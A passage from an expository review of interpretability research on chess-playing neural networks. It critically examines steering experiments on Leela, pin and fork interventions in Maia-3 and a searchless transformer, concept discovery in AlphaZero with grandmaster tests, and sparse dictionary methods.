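To describe what the last layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues measured concept preference, the average change in a Stockfish term when a move is drawn from a layer's probabilities:

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m at layer ℓ, s is the current position and s_m is the position after m. The sum covers all legal moves. Stockfish's code computes c from the board, so the method doesn't use a probe.

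Suppose a position has only two legal moves. A risky capture lowers the player's own king safety by 40 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and a quiet move raises it by 10. If layer 12 gives the capture 80%, its preference is

0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 10 = −30.

If the final output gives the capture only 10%, the preference becomes

0.1 × (−40) + 0.9 × 10 = +5.

The increase of 35 centipawns comes entirely from the change in move probabilities.

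A positive change always means an improvement for the player to move, so a positive preference on "opponent threats" means that the layer favours moves that reduce the threats against that player.

The researchers computed these averages on 10,000 positions from games between chess engines and focused on four terms. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, this preference weakens, and the preference for moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats grows. By the final output, the four preferences have similar values.

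This fits the explanation that late layers favour safety, but better play in general could produce some of the same shift. The readout's rating roughly doubles between layer 11 and the final output. A stronger player leaves fewer pieces undefended, and Stockfish counts an undefended piece as a threat, so the preference for reducing threats could rise simply because the later readouts blunder less. The averages also come from ordinary positions, so they don't show what happens in the forgotten puzzles.

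### Steering against safety

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the preference for safety causes the forgetting by steering Leela against that preference. They built the steering vector from a gradient, the direction in the activations that would most increase the final output's preference for a concept.

The two-move example shows what this gradient contains. Raising move m's score before the softmax changes the final preference Δc_L at the rate

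π_L(m) · (Δc_m − Δc_L)

where Δc_m is the change in the concept that the move causes. With the final probabilities of 10% and 90%, the rate for the capture is 0.1 × (−40 − 5) = −4.5, and the rate for the quiet move is 0.9 × (10 − 5) = +4.5. A push along the gradient therefore favours the quiet move, and a push against it favours the capture. The gradient at an earlier layer follows from working backwards through the network to find which activations would change the scores in this way.

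The researchers averaged the gradients over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares to get one 768-number vector for each concept and layer. They added this vector to every square with a strength α, measured in multiples of the activations' average length at that layer. They tried strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on 10,000 general puzzles. To avoid reporting a strength that did well by chance, they picked the strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits.

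Without steering, Leela solved 88.6% of the puzzles. Reducing the emphasis on opponent threats at layer 13 gave the best result, 92.4%. Choosing the concept and layer on the first half as well gave 92.3%, and the chosen concept was one of the four safety-related terms in every split.

At the best fixed setting, α = −0.5, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but lost 129 that it had solved before. At the same setting, it also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that appeared in both sets. These puzzles had not influenced the choice of setting, so this is strong evidence that the effect carries over to new puzzles of the same kind.

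Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles (those an earlier layer had solved) in the general set and 34.4% of those for which the logit lens found no correct answer at any layer. These figures imply that roughly 280 of the 519 gained puzzles came from the first group and 240 from the second. An earlier layer may have found the solution to some of the 240 without the logit lens detecting it. But a vector that only makes forcing moves more likely would also solve new puzzles, whether or not an earlier layer had found the answer.

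### How specific is the effect?

The researchers compared the concept vectors with 50 random directions, choosing the strength for each in the same way. Three of the four safety-related terms improved the solve rate at every layer and clearly beat the random average. The fourth, own king safety, helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9% at best. Exposing the opponent's king worked better and was among the top three terms, whose best solve rates were 91.8–92.4%. The evidence that threats and attacking chances drive Leela's choice of move is therefore stronger than the evidence that its own king's safety does.

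Beating random directions doesn't show that the named concept causes the effect, just as it didn't for the bishop-pair vector in the two-number network. Many of Stockfish's other terms, including those for individual types of piece, also beat the random average, although their effects were smaller and less consistent. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that these terms correlate with the kinds of move that solve puzzles.

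They tested this explanation by measuring, for 31 terms, how well the change in each term distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates. Steering tended to work better with terms that distinguished these moves better, with correlations of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the best overall solve rate. Opponent threats, own threats and the opponent's king vulnerability still did better than this relationship predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other terms. Own king safety did only slightly better than predicted.

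The type of move explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it. A more direct control would use the same gradient method to build a vector for "the move is a capture, check or sacrifice" and compare its solve rate with that of the opponent-threat vector. Another useful test would steer with the opponent-threat vector in positions where the only good move is a quiet defence. If the vector changes how much weight the network gives to threats, it should make Leela fail to defend.

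*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used two controls on language models that would also work well for Leela. The first kept the examples but shuffled their labels before building the steering vector. In chess, this would mean shuffling the concept changes among the legal moves in each position. The second compared the steering vectors with random vectors that altered the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount, which is stricter than matching them by length. The steering vectors passed both tests, but the paper cautions that an effect specific to one direction doesn't make that direction the only representation of the behaviour.

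### Does the network read a threats variable?

The gradient method starts with a preference in the output and finds activations that influence it, so the steering vector isn't a decoded representation of threats, even if its effect is specific to them. A network that had no variable for threats and merely scored quiet moves higher would normally have such a direction too, because quiet moves change Stockfish's threats term. The experiment shows that the vector can shift Leela's choices along this axis, but not that an earlier layer computes how serious the threats are and a later one uses the result.

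*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* gives an example of the stronger evidence that this would take. The study trained a language model to write down the state of a simple system after each of a series of operations, then edited the internal value of one state without changing the text. The model applied the next operation to the edited state in 80% of cases for one system and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for random edits. Changing the next operation changed the answer to match. The edit had therefore supplied a value that the model then used, rather than pushing it towards one particular answer.

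A comparable chess experiment would edit the activations to represent a threat to a particular piece. Leela should defend or move a knight on c6 if the edit adds a threat to it, and should save a bishop on b7 if the edit adds the same kind of threat there instead. Sandmann and colleagues' vector can't single out a threatened piece, because it adds the same 768 numbers to all 64 squares. It might change the importance of threats in general.

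Some results show that later layers respond to the edit. Steering towards attacks on the opponent's king at layer 2 raised the solve rate to 92.1%, nearly as much as the best edit at layer 13, although the network then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, it changed the readouts from intermediate layers only slightly. About three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log-odds arose in the final layer. An edit at layer 2 therefore changes information that the final layer uses to set the move probabilities. That information could be an assessment of danger, a general tendency towards risky moves, or something people have no name for.

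Probes for the same Stockfish terms could help connect the two kinds of evidence. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier for each term on a different Leela network, using the highest-scoring 5% and lowest-scoring 5% of 200,000 positions. They then used how much a move changed each classifier's output to decide which concepts a language model should mention in its commentary. Human judges scored the comments 0.60 for correctness, compared with 0.43 when the language model had only Leela's evaluation. The improvement shows that the classifiers extract useful information about the position, but a concept can help explain a move to a reader without having influenced Leela's choice.

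An experimenter could train a probe for opponent threats on the network that Sandmann and colleagues studied, remove the probe's direction from the steering vector, and test whether the remaining vector still recovers forgotten puzzles. If it did, the effect would not depend on the variable that the probe reads. The probe might also fail, as McGrath and colleagues' probes for Stockfish's threats term largely did on AlphaZero. In that case, Leela could still be sensitive to danger in a way that affects its moves without representing danger as Stockfish does.

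Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't describe how the network implements its preference for safety, and that Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever Leela computes. The terms assess the position one move ahead, so they miss a sacrifice that makes the king safe three moves later. All of the causal tests used a single network. Sandmann and colleagues call the steering experiment a proof of concept, but they describe safety preferences as a primary cause of the forgetting. The results support the narrower claim that a push towards riskier moves recovers most forgotten puzzles, and that threats describe this push better than Stockfish's other terms do.

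## Do interventions on pins and forks show that the network uses those concepts?

Steering Leela away from safe moves changed which puzzles it solved, but did not show whether the network represents threats in anything like the way Stockfish defines them. Pins and forks are easier to test because they are defined much more precisely. The rules of chess determine whether a piece is pinned, and a short program can find every move that attacks a king and a queen at once.

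In an absolute pin, a piece stands between its own king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen, and it can't leave the line without exposing the king to check. For example, if White has a king on e1 and a knight on e4, Black has a rook on e8, and the rest of the e-file is empty, the knight has no legal move. White might also have a pawn on d3 guarding the knight and a bishop on c5, while Black has a king on g8 and a second rook on c8. The knight then appears to guard the bishop, but the c8 rook can safely take the bishop because the knight can't legally recapture.

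In a fork, one piece attacks two valuable pieces at once. If Black's king is on g8 and Black's queen is on d5, a white knight moving to e7 gives check and attacks the queen. Unless Black can capture the knight, the king has to move, and White can then take the queen.

Networks seem to contain information about pins and forks. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on Maia-3, the network that imitates human players at a chosen rating, and many of its features were most active on the squares involved in a pin or a fork. They interpreted these features by looking at the positions that activated them most, without intervening on them. Three other projects from 2026 did intervene, but each result turned out to be weaker evidence for a concept than it first appeared.

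### The pin direction and its placebo

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, is a case study of the 270-million-parameter searchless network that Ruoss and colleagues published in 2024. The network evaluates one candidate move at a time, like the network of the same size in Lomasov and colleagues' Chess960 tests. To play, it estimates the player's winning chances after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. It solved 94.2% of 10,000 puzzles in tests by Monroe and colleagues.

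A linear probe identified pins in this network much better than probes trained on the board input, on an untrained model or with random labels. Few chess probing studies make all three comparisons, and together they are good evidence that pins can be decoded from the network.

Pushing the activations along a pin direction, built from a difference of means, changed the network's value predictions. The study compared this direction with a placebo, a direction for the broader concept of king–slider alignment. A slider is a rook, bishop or queen, and it is aligned when it stands on the same line as the enemy king, whether or not it pins anything. If we add a black pawn on e6 to the example above, the rook and the king are still aligned, but the knight is free to move. When the two interventions were equal in size, the placebo changed the value predictions more than the pin direction did, although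 the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

A comparison with random directions, which the first section showed to be easy to pass, would not have revealed this problem. For a small push of size α along a direction d of length 1, the output changes by about

α(g · d)

where g is the gradient of the output. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the size of the activations that Lomasov and colleagues probed, the cosine between a random direction and g is typically about 1/√1024, or 0.03. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 therefore beats more than 99% of random directions, although it has only a tenth of the largest possible effect. Almost any direction related to the safety of a king might pass that test.

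In the bishop-pair example in the first section, the steering vector worked because it also contained the direction for an open centre. Overlap with the alignment direction can't explain the pin direction's effect, because the two directions have almost nothing in common. But the placebo shows that the value output responds strongly to at least one other direction, so a large response to the pin direction isn't evidence that pins have a special role. The network may still use pins. It might work them out from an alignment and the number of pieces in between, in which case a push towards "aligned" could affect its evaluation of pins, checks and discovered attacks at once.

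### A changed evaluation and an unchanged move

The pin study also reports that the intervention rarely changed the recommended move, though it often changed the network's evaluation. The network outputs its evaluation as one of a set of value ranges (buckets), and the evaluation counts as changed if it lands in a different bucket.

The two counts can differ. Suppose three candidate moves have estimated winning chances of 62%, 58% and 41%, and each bucket is one percentage point wide. An edit that adds three points to every estimate moves all three into new buckets, but the first move is still the best. To change the choice, the edit would have to raise another move's estimate by more than four points relative to the first move's. A pin is a feature of the position before any candidate move, so an edit that adds "there is a pin" may well shift all the estimates in a similar way.

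When a network evaluates moves one at a time, a single changed evaluation is very weak evidence of which move it will play. To find that out, the study had to score every legal move with the edit in place. This problem matters less for networks like Leela, where researchers usually measure the probability of a particular move.

The probe and the intervention also worked best at different layers, both in the 270-million-parameter network and in a 9-million-parameter version. As with Davis and colleagues' board edits, this mismatch isn't strong evidence against the network using the concepts, but it means researchers should also intervene at layers other than the one where their probe is most accurate.

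### A head that looked like a fork detector

Litman looked for forks in the smallest Maia-3 network, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers of eight attention heads, numbered from 0. Each head in Maia-3 combines two kinds of attention. One depends mainly on what stands on the squares, and the other adds a bias that depends mainly on how the squares relate geometrically. Monroe and colleagues compared attention patterns for the same square in two different positions and found an average correlation of 0.77 for the geometric part and 0.23 for the other part.

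In one example, the first part picks out important pieces and the geometric part picks out squares a rook's move away from c1. Together they link White's rook on c1 to a pinned black knight on c5. The head might make the same link if the knight were not pinned, so attention to the pieces in a motif is poor evidence that a head recognises the motif.

Litman collected knight moves from Lichess games that attack the king and queen together, capture nothing and don't allow an immediate recapture. Litman then used the logit lens to read the score of each forking move after every step of the network's computation. In about 92% of 500 positions, the score first passed a chosen threshold immediately after the attention step in layer 5. The same was true of only about 18% of the network's second-best moves, so good moves don't all receive their scores at this step.

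Removing head 5 from that layer lowered the score of the forking move by 2.78 on average over 100 forks. No other head in the layer changed it by more than 0.14. If the scores of all other moves stay the same, a fall of 2.78 takes a move from a probability of 50% to about 6%. The fork stopped being the network's first choice in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 when any other head in the layer was removed. A search through the heads of every layer, using 300 knight forks, also ranked this head as the most influential.

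This experiment seems to meet most of the requirements for the highest level of evidence. The intervention often changes the chosen move, and the same intervention on neighbouring heads seldom does. That comparison controls for the location of the damage, but it can't show which property of the moves made the head important. Every move in the test was a knight move, so the head may matter for knight moves in general.

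### The same fork with a pawn

To separate the effect of forks from that of knight moves, Litman repeated the ablation on pawn moves that fork a king and queen and on knight moves that fork nothing. The "empty" attacks in the table are knight moves that attack a piece without creating a real threat. A negative number means the head had been supporting the move, and a positive number means the head had been suppressing it.

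| Type of move | Positions | Average change in score without the head |
|---|---|---|
| Knight forks king and queen | 100 | −2.78 |
| Pawn forks king and queen | 250 | +0.10 |
| Knight makes an empty attack on a queen | 400 | +0.56 |
| Knight makes an empty attack on a rook | 400 | +0.13 |
| Knight makes an empty attack on a bishop | 400 | −0.01 |
| Knight makes an empty attack on a pawn | 400 | −0.11 |

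The head has almost no effect on pawn forks, so it can't be a general fork detector. It also affects knight moves that don't create forks, raising the scores of some and lowering others. In one position, removing the head lowered the score by 1.13 for a strong knight move that attacked only the queen, compared with 2.01 for a fork on a similar board.

Litman then sorted other knight moves by whether they were good or bad and by whether they created a genuine threat. Removing the head lowered the score of good attacking moves by 0.67 and of good quiet moves by 0.30. It raised the score of bad attacking moves by 0.27 and of bad quiet moves by 0.78. The head therefore seems to favor good knight moves over bad ones. Apart from its support for forks of the king and queen, its largest average effect is to suppress bad quiet moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen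 Chess Transformer*, a later paper by Litman, also describes the head as suppressing "aimless" knight moves.

Part of the difference between good and bad moves may come from how Litman chose them. A good move was one the network ranked first, and a bad move had to have a probability of at most 2%. If a head raised and lowered move scores at random, the moves ranked first would tend to be ones it had raised, and those near the bottom ones it had lowered. Removing the head would then lower the "good" scores and raise the "bad" ones, even though its effect was unrelated to move quality. This selection effect can't easily explain why bad quiet moves rise almost three times as much as bad attacking moves, since Litman used the same cut-offs for both. Repeating the comparison on other heads would show how much of the rest is due to selection.

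The network's treatment of the two halves of a fork is also informative. Litman edited the positions so that the same knight move gave check without attacking the queen, attacked the queen without giving check, or did neither. The interaction between the two halves is

I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

where each term is the score of the knight move in that version of the position. A check alone usually wins nothing, and a queen that is attacked alone can simply move away. Together they win the queen, so a network that recognises the fork as such should give it more than the two halves combined, which would make I positive. But I was close to zero through most of the network and reached only about 1.5 at the end. By that measure, layer 5 mostly adds the value of a check to the value of attacking a queen. The combination itself may matter only in the last layer, if at all.

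These results come from the smallest Maia-3 network at high skill settings, and Litman refined the rules for selecting positions during the study. The evidence that the head is specific to knights comes mainly from the comparison with pawns, but that comparison is clear enough to rule out the original interpretation.

### Forks at different skill levels

Litman's later paper uses a larger Maia-3 network with 23 million parameters and 16 heads per layer, so its head numbers don't correspond to those in the smaller one. An earlier section described its main finding, which is that the heads affecting a move lie deeper on average when the network imitates stronger players. The average depth is

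depth = Σ ℓ · m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

where m_ℓ is the total size of the changes in the move's score when Litman removes each head in layer ℓ in turn.

Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks but only 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. These figures come from positions in which the fork was the network's first choice at every rating (238 to 368 per piece), so the network's changing preferences can't explain them. If a single mechanism handled all forks, we might expect the increases to be more similar across the four pieces.

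The average depth can rise even if the early heads keep working as before. Suppose the heads in layers 2 and 6 each have a total effect of 1, which gives an average depth of 4. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3 and layer 2 stays the same, the average depth becomes (2 × 1 + 6 × 3)/4 = 5. Litman found roughly this pattern. One head in layer 2 had a steady effect of 0.5 to 0.75 on forks by every type of piece. Two deeper heads, in layers 5 and 7, grew four to eight times more influential on knight forks and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2500.

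The head in layer 2 is a better candidate for a general fork mechanism than the knight head in the smaller network, because it affects forks by all four pieces. But it attends mostly to valuable pieces that are diagonally close to one another, and it could just be passing their positions to later layers. It would support a claim about forks only if it mattered more for forks than for other strong moves by the same pieces.

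The paper also compares how far different motifs shift with skill, using 350 Lichess puzzles for each. To allow for the general trend, it subtracts the shift for the network's best other move in the same position. The remaining shift is 0.20 layers for forks of all kinds, 0.08 for pins and 0.01 for sacrifices. The same calculation gives 0.51 for knight forks of a king and queen. The paper suggests that the network organises its computation by type of piece more than by type of move. This agrees with the knight, bishop and rook heads that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela. It also suggests that what chess players call a "fork" may be spread over several mechanisms in the network, none of which handles only forks.

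### Steering towards the right move

The third project, *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026), starts from the desired behaviour and builds vectors that make a network better at puzzles with forks, pins or skewers. A skewer is like a pin with the more valuable piece in front, so when that piece moves away, the one behind it can be captured. The network was Maia-1500, an older network that imitates players rated around 1500. It uses Leela's format for positions and moves but isn't one of Leela's own networks.

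For each motif they took 40 puzzles and computed

v = average of ∇_h π(m*)

where π(m*) is the probability that the network gives to the puzzle's correct move m*, and ∇_h is the gradient with respect to the activations. Adding v pushes the activations in the direction that, on average, most increases the probability of the correct move. One motif's vector consists of 64 numbers for each of the network's six blocks, and the network receives the same 64 numbers on every square.

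On new puzzles with the same motif, the vectors raised the logarithm of the correct move's probability by 0.403 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 1.5. This gain was slightly larger than the gain from fine-tuning the weights of all six blocks under the same limit on how much the move probabilities could change. Networks that imitate players rated 1100 and 1900 improved by similar amounts.

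Yet the label "fork" affected v only by determining which 40 puzzles went into the average. A vector that made the network more sensitive to undefended pieces, more likely to give check or generally stronger would also raise the probability of the correct move in fork puzzles. By contrast, the steering vectors for threats in the previous section came from a function that measures threats.

The results for combinations suggest that the vectors have a lot in common. Combining vectors increased the gain on every motif by roughly half or more, and with all three active, the average gain was 0.804, twice that of one vector alone. If each vector affected only its own motif, adding the pin vector to the fork vector would leave performance on fork puzzles about the same.

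The overlap can be estimated from how much the vectors change the network's move probabilities. Poupart and colleagues scaled each vector to produce a change of 0.1 on a standard measure, the KL divergence. For small edits, this measure grows with the square of the edit's size, so three vectors produce a combined change of about

0.3 + 0.6ρ

where ρ is the average correlation between their effects. Three unrelated effects would give 0.3 and three identical ones would give 0.9. The measured value was 0.689, which implies a correlation of about 0.65. The estimate is rough because 0.689 is no longer a small change, but it suggests that the three vectors do largely the same thing. A direct test would apply the fork vector alone to pin puzzles, and to positions where the best move is quiet.

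The vectors' effect must still depend on information about the position, because adding the same numbers everywhere can't by itself tell the network which move is correct. The vectors also worked much better early in the network. Editing only the first block gave a gain of 0.417, compared with 0.152 for the last block. Later layers evidently do something useful with the change, but the experiment doesn't identify what the change represents. Poupart and colleagues caution that a behavioural effect doesn't establish what a vector means.

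Their work also shows a limit of difference-of-means vectors, such as the one in the pin study. In a simple maze with two routes to the goal, they tried to make a network prefer the upper route. Where the routes divide, the network's activations are the same whichever route it is about to take, so the difference between the averages there is zero. Averaging over whole journeys gives a vector that describes where the network ends up after choosing. This vector left the probability of the upper route almost unchanged, at 0.41 compared with 0.43 without an edit, while the gradient method raised it to 0.82. Similarly, comparing positions with and without forks may give a vector for "a fork is available", which might not make the network play the fork. The network could still be using information about forks even if such a vector has no effect on the move.

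### Controls for a claim of use

These failures suggest that a claim about pins or forks should include three controls, which the rook and bishop position can illustrate. With the pin, Black should take the bishop on c5. Adding the black pawn on e6 removes the pin, although the king and the rook on e8 are still aligned. The knight can then recapture, and Black would lose a rook for a bishop.

An experimenter could start from the version with the extra pawn and edit the activations to represent a pin on the knight. If the network uses pins, this edit should make it much more likely to take the bishop. The first control is an edit of equal size along the direction for king–slider alignment, which should have little effect on that capture because the king and rook are already aligned. The experimenter could also match the two edits by how much they alter move probabilities in unrelated positions.

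The second control is to repeat the test with other pieces. A pin direction found with rooks on files should also work for bishops on diagonals, and intervening on a component that detects forks should affect how the network handles pawn and bishop forks as well as knight forks. If an intervention works for only one piece, the result may still be real, but the claim should be limited to that piece.

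The third is to count how often the chosen move changes, and whether it changes to the move that the concept predicts. A higher probability for the correct move isn't enough if another move still ranks first, and counting changes alone isn't enough either. Litman's ablation removed the forking move from first place in 62 of 100 positions. This showed that the head affected the choice of move, but not that it represented forks.

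Jiao and colleagues used some of these controls in their study of Maia-2. They retrained the network's last layer separately for each chess concept, then tested each new layer on positions selected for other concepts, where it lost much of its advantage. This test is closer to a related-concept control than a comparison with random vectors is, although a layer trained on positions with a threatened queen might simply learn to move the queen. Their comparison with random features is still worth including, because amplifying random features reduced blunders about a quarter as much as amplifying the concept's own features did.

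The proof by Sutter and colleagues in the first section implies that passing these controls would still mean little if the experimenter placed no limit on the map between activations and concepts. In one of their experiments, though, a map trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with new names. An edit for pins or forks should therefore also have to work on kinds of positions that were not used to find it.

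## What do methods without human labels find, and does it affect play?

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Litman's work on forks suggests that this limitation matters, since a network's categories may not match human ones. A network that learned chess through self-play may also use unnamed concepts that no list of human concepts would include.

In an early attempt to work without labels, McGrath and colleagues split AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns and could interpret several of them by looking at examples. Later researchers have either started from the lines of play that AlphaZero's search prefers or broken the activations into many more features.

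### Concepts from preferred lines

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that might be new even to the best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; preprint 2023). They assume that some concept explains why the search rates one line above another, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the activations.

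Let z_t⁺ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers look for a vector v that solves

minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T.

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. For a concept the player wants to avoid, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum favours a vector with few non-zero entries. The problem is convex, so standard software can reliably find the best solution. T was 5 or 10, and the rejected lines could branch off at several points, each adding more constraints. The researchers used only pairs of lines that differed clearly in the value the search gave them or in how often it visited them.

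A vector of zeros satisfies all the constraints as printed, so a working version has to require a margin, such as v · (z_t⁺ − z_t⁻) ≥ 1. Even then, finding a solution is weak evidence that the vector represents a concept. A vector at the end of AlphaZero's shared blocks has 16,384 entries, while one starting position gives at most a few dozen constraints, so some vector will separate almost any two sets of lines, even if no concept distinguishes them.

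The method therefore depends on how the researchers choose positions and filter the vectors. They took 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games, and in each one the final network and a version rated 75 points lower preferred different moves. This choice favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Testing whether a concept can be taught

For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected "prototypes", which are other positions where the same vector satisfies the constraints. They then took an early copy of AlphaZero that chose the final network's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this student network to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

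Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes raised students' agreement with the final network as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training did. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less. However, the students trained on prototypes did better even when tested on random positions, so part of the benefit may come from prototypes being better training material in general.

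An experiment in the preprint gives some evidence that the lessons are more specific. The researchers linked concepts that tended to occur in the same positions, then trained students on one concept and tested them on others. Students improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how easy each concept was to learn.

### Testing whether a concept is new

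The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on grandmasters' games. For each set of games, the researchers found the main directions along which the activations lie. They then measured how well k of these directions could reconstruct the concept vector:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If a vector has length 1, and the directions from human games leave a squared error of 0.4 while those from AlphaZero's games leave 0.3, its novelty score is 0.1. A vector passed only if its score was positive for every k tested. This requirement removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving less than 2% of the original set.

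Passing this filter is weaker evidence of novelty than it may appear. The vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games have an advantage in reconstructing them. Extracting vectors from human games in the same way and counting how many pass would show the size of this advantage. The score also depends on how AlphaZero's network responds to human games, and players may know ideas that seldom appear in their games.

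Schut and colleagues also report that activations at the end of the shared blocks span 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the inputs for the two sets of games span almost the same number. They treat the number of dimensions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. But a dimension along which the activations barely vary counts as much as one that affects every move, so the extra 5% doesn't show that AlphaZero has important concepts that people lack.

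### Four grandmasters before and after study

One test involved four grandmasters, listed in the preprint's acknowledgements as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each spent two hours on puzzles from three or four concepts, an hour studying AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and two hours on new puzzles from the same concepts. They were never told which concept a puzzle came from.

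In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked Black into moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying and two of four afterwards. The researchers can describe the concept only loosely, as using tactics and the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces.

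| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did not change on 3 and declined on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. If 8 concepts improved by at least one puzzle, 2 declined by at least one, and the total gain was 11, the ordinary standard error is at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

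Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no control. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions, so the gain may come from learning what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers acknowledge that the study phase may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players at this level are less susceptible. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. In the second test, the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes and then played something else.

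### Does AlphaZero use the concepts it can teach?

If a vector is teachable, the positions it selects share something a learner can pick up. Neither the student networks nor the grandmasters received the vector itself, so the vector could be useful for sorting positions even if AlphaZero's output doesn't depend on it. For example, the unused bishop-pair number in the first section's two-number network could select positions for a lesson on playing with two bishops.

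A vector might also simply increase with the network's evaluation rather than represent a new concept. The search tends to choose lines that it evaluates highly, so such a vector would satisfy many of the constraints.

The preprint does include an intervention, but reports it only for human-labelled strategic themes such as knight outposts. The researchers edited the activations z as follows:

z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

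They then counted how often the network's first choice was one of the puzzle's accepted moves. Amplifying a theme could raise this number. They set β to 0.01, so the added vector is never more than 1% as long as the original activations. At α = 0.5, the edit halves the activations and adds a vector 0.5% of their original length. Part of the effect might therefore come from shrinking the activations. The researchers could check this by making the same edit without v. Vectors that better separated preferred from rejected lines produced larger gains, which suggests that the direction matters too. But those vectors also belonged to different themes, which might explain some of the difference.

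They report no such test for the discovered concepts. People and networks have learned something about AlphaZero's choices from these concepts, but no one has shown that the concepts influence those choices.

### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary doesn't need preferred and rejected lines. It approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is a learned vector, b is a constant vector, and each f says how active that feature is. A penalty on feature activity keeps most of the f's at zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the positions that activate a feature most and try to give it a name.

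Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined this approach with the preferred and rejected lines of Schut and colleagues. The autoencoder receives Leela's activations for a starting position together with those for a later position from one of the lines. Training pushes one group of features, c, to be the same for both lines, and another group, d, to be active for only one of them. The extra penalty is

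Σ|c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ|d⁺ · d⁻|

where the signs mark the preferred and rejected lines.

The separation mostly failed. A classifier that used the d features to tell the two kinds of line apart had an F1 score of 0.566, compared with 0.537 for the c features, which should carry no information about the difference. Random guessing on balanced data would score 0.5. Poupart presents hand-picked features that seem to detect protected pieces and rook threats, but doesn't test whether changing them affects Leela's move.

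Examples like these don't show how much of a network's knowledge a dictionary has captured. Board games make this easier to measure, because a program can list the true facts about each position. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen and eight co-authors trained more than 500 dictionaries on his 8-layer chess model and as many on the Othello model from Li and colleagues. They proposed two scores based on facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". For coverage, they found the single feature that best matched each fact and averaged the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they found every feature that was at least 95% precise for a fact, then predicted the fact whenever any of those features was active.

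| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A dictionary can have low coverage and still reconstruct the board well if it splits one fact among several features. Suppose three features each detect a knight on f3 in a different third of the positions where it occurs, with no false alarms. Each has an F1 score of 0.5, but together they detect every such knight. The best dictionaries still reconstruct the chess board less accurately than linear probes, so they lose some of the information in the activations. Davis and colleagues' autoencoder features were also much worse than probes for editing the board.

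These scores can show differences that label-free measures miss. Dictionaries with 8,192 features scored better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes did about equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and accuracy. But the scores rely on concepts that people have already named, which dictionaries were meant to avoid, so a feature for an unnamed concept doesn't improve the score. They also don't measure whether the model uses a feature.

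### Leela's layers as sparse features

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by Rui Lin and colleagues, goes furthest in connecting features found without human labels to moves. It studies BT4, a 15-layer Leela network with 1,024 activations for each square. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward (MLP) step, which processes each square separately. The researchers trained a sparse approximation of each of these 30 steps.

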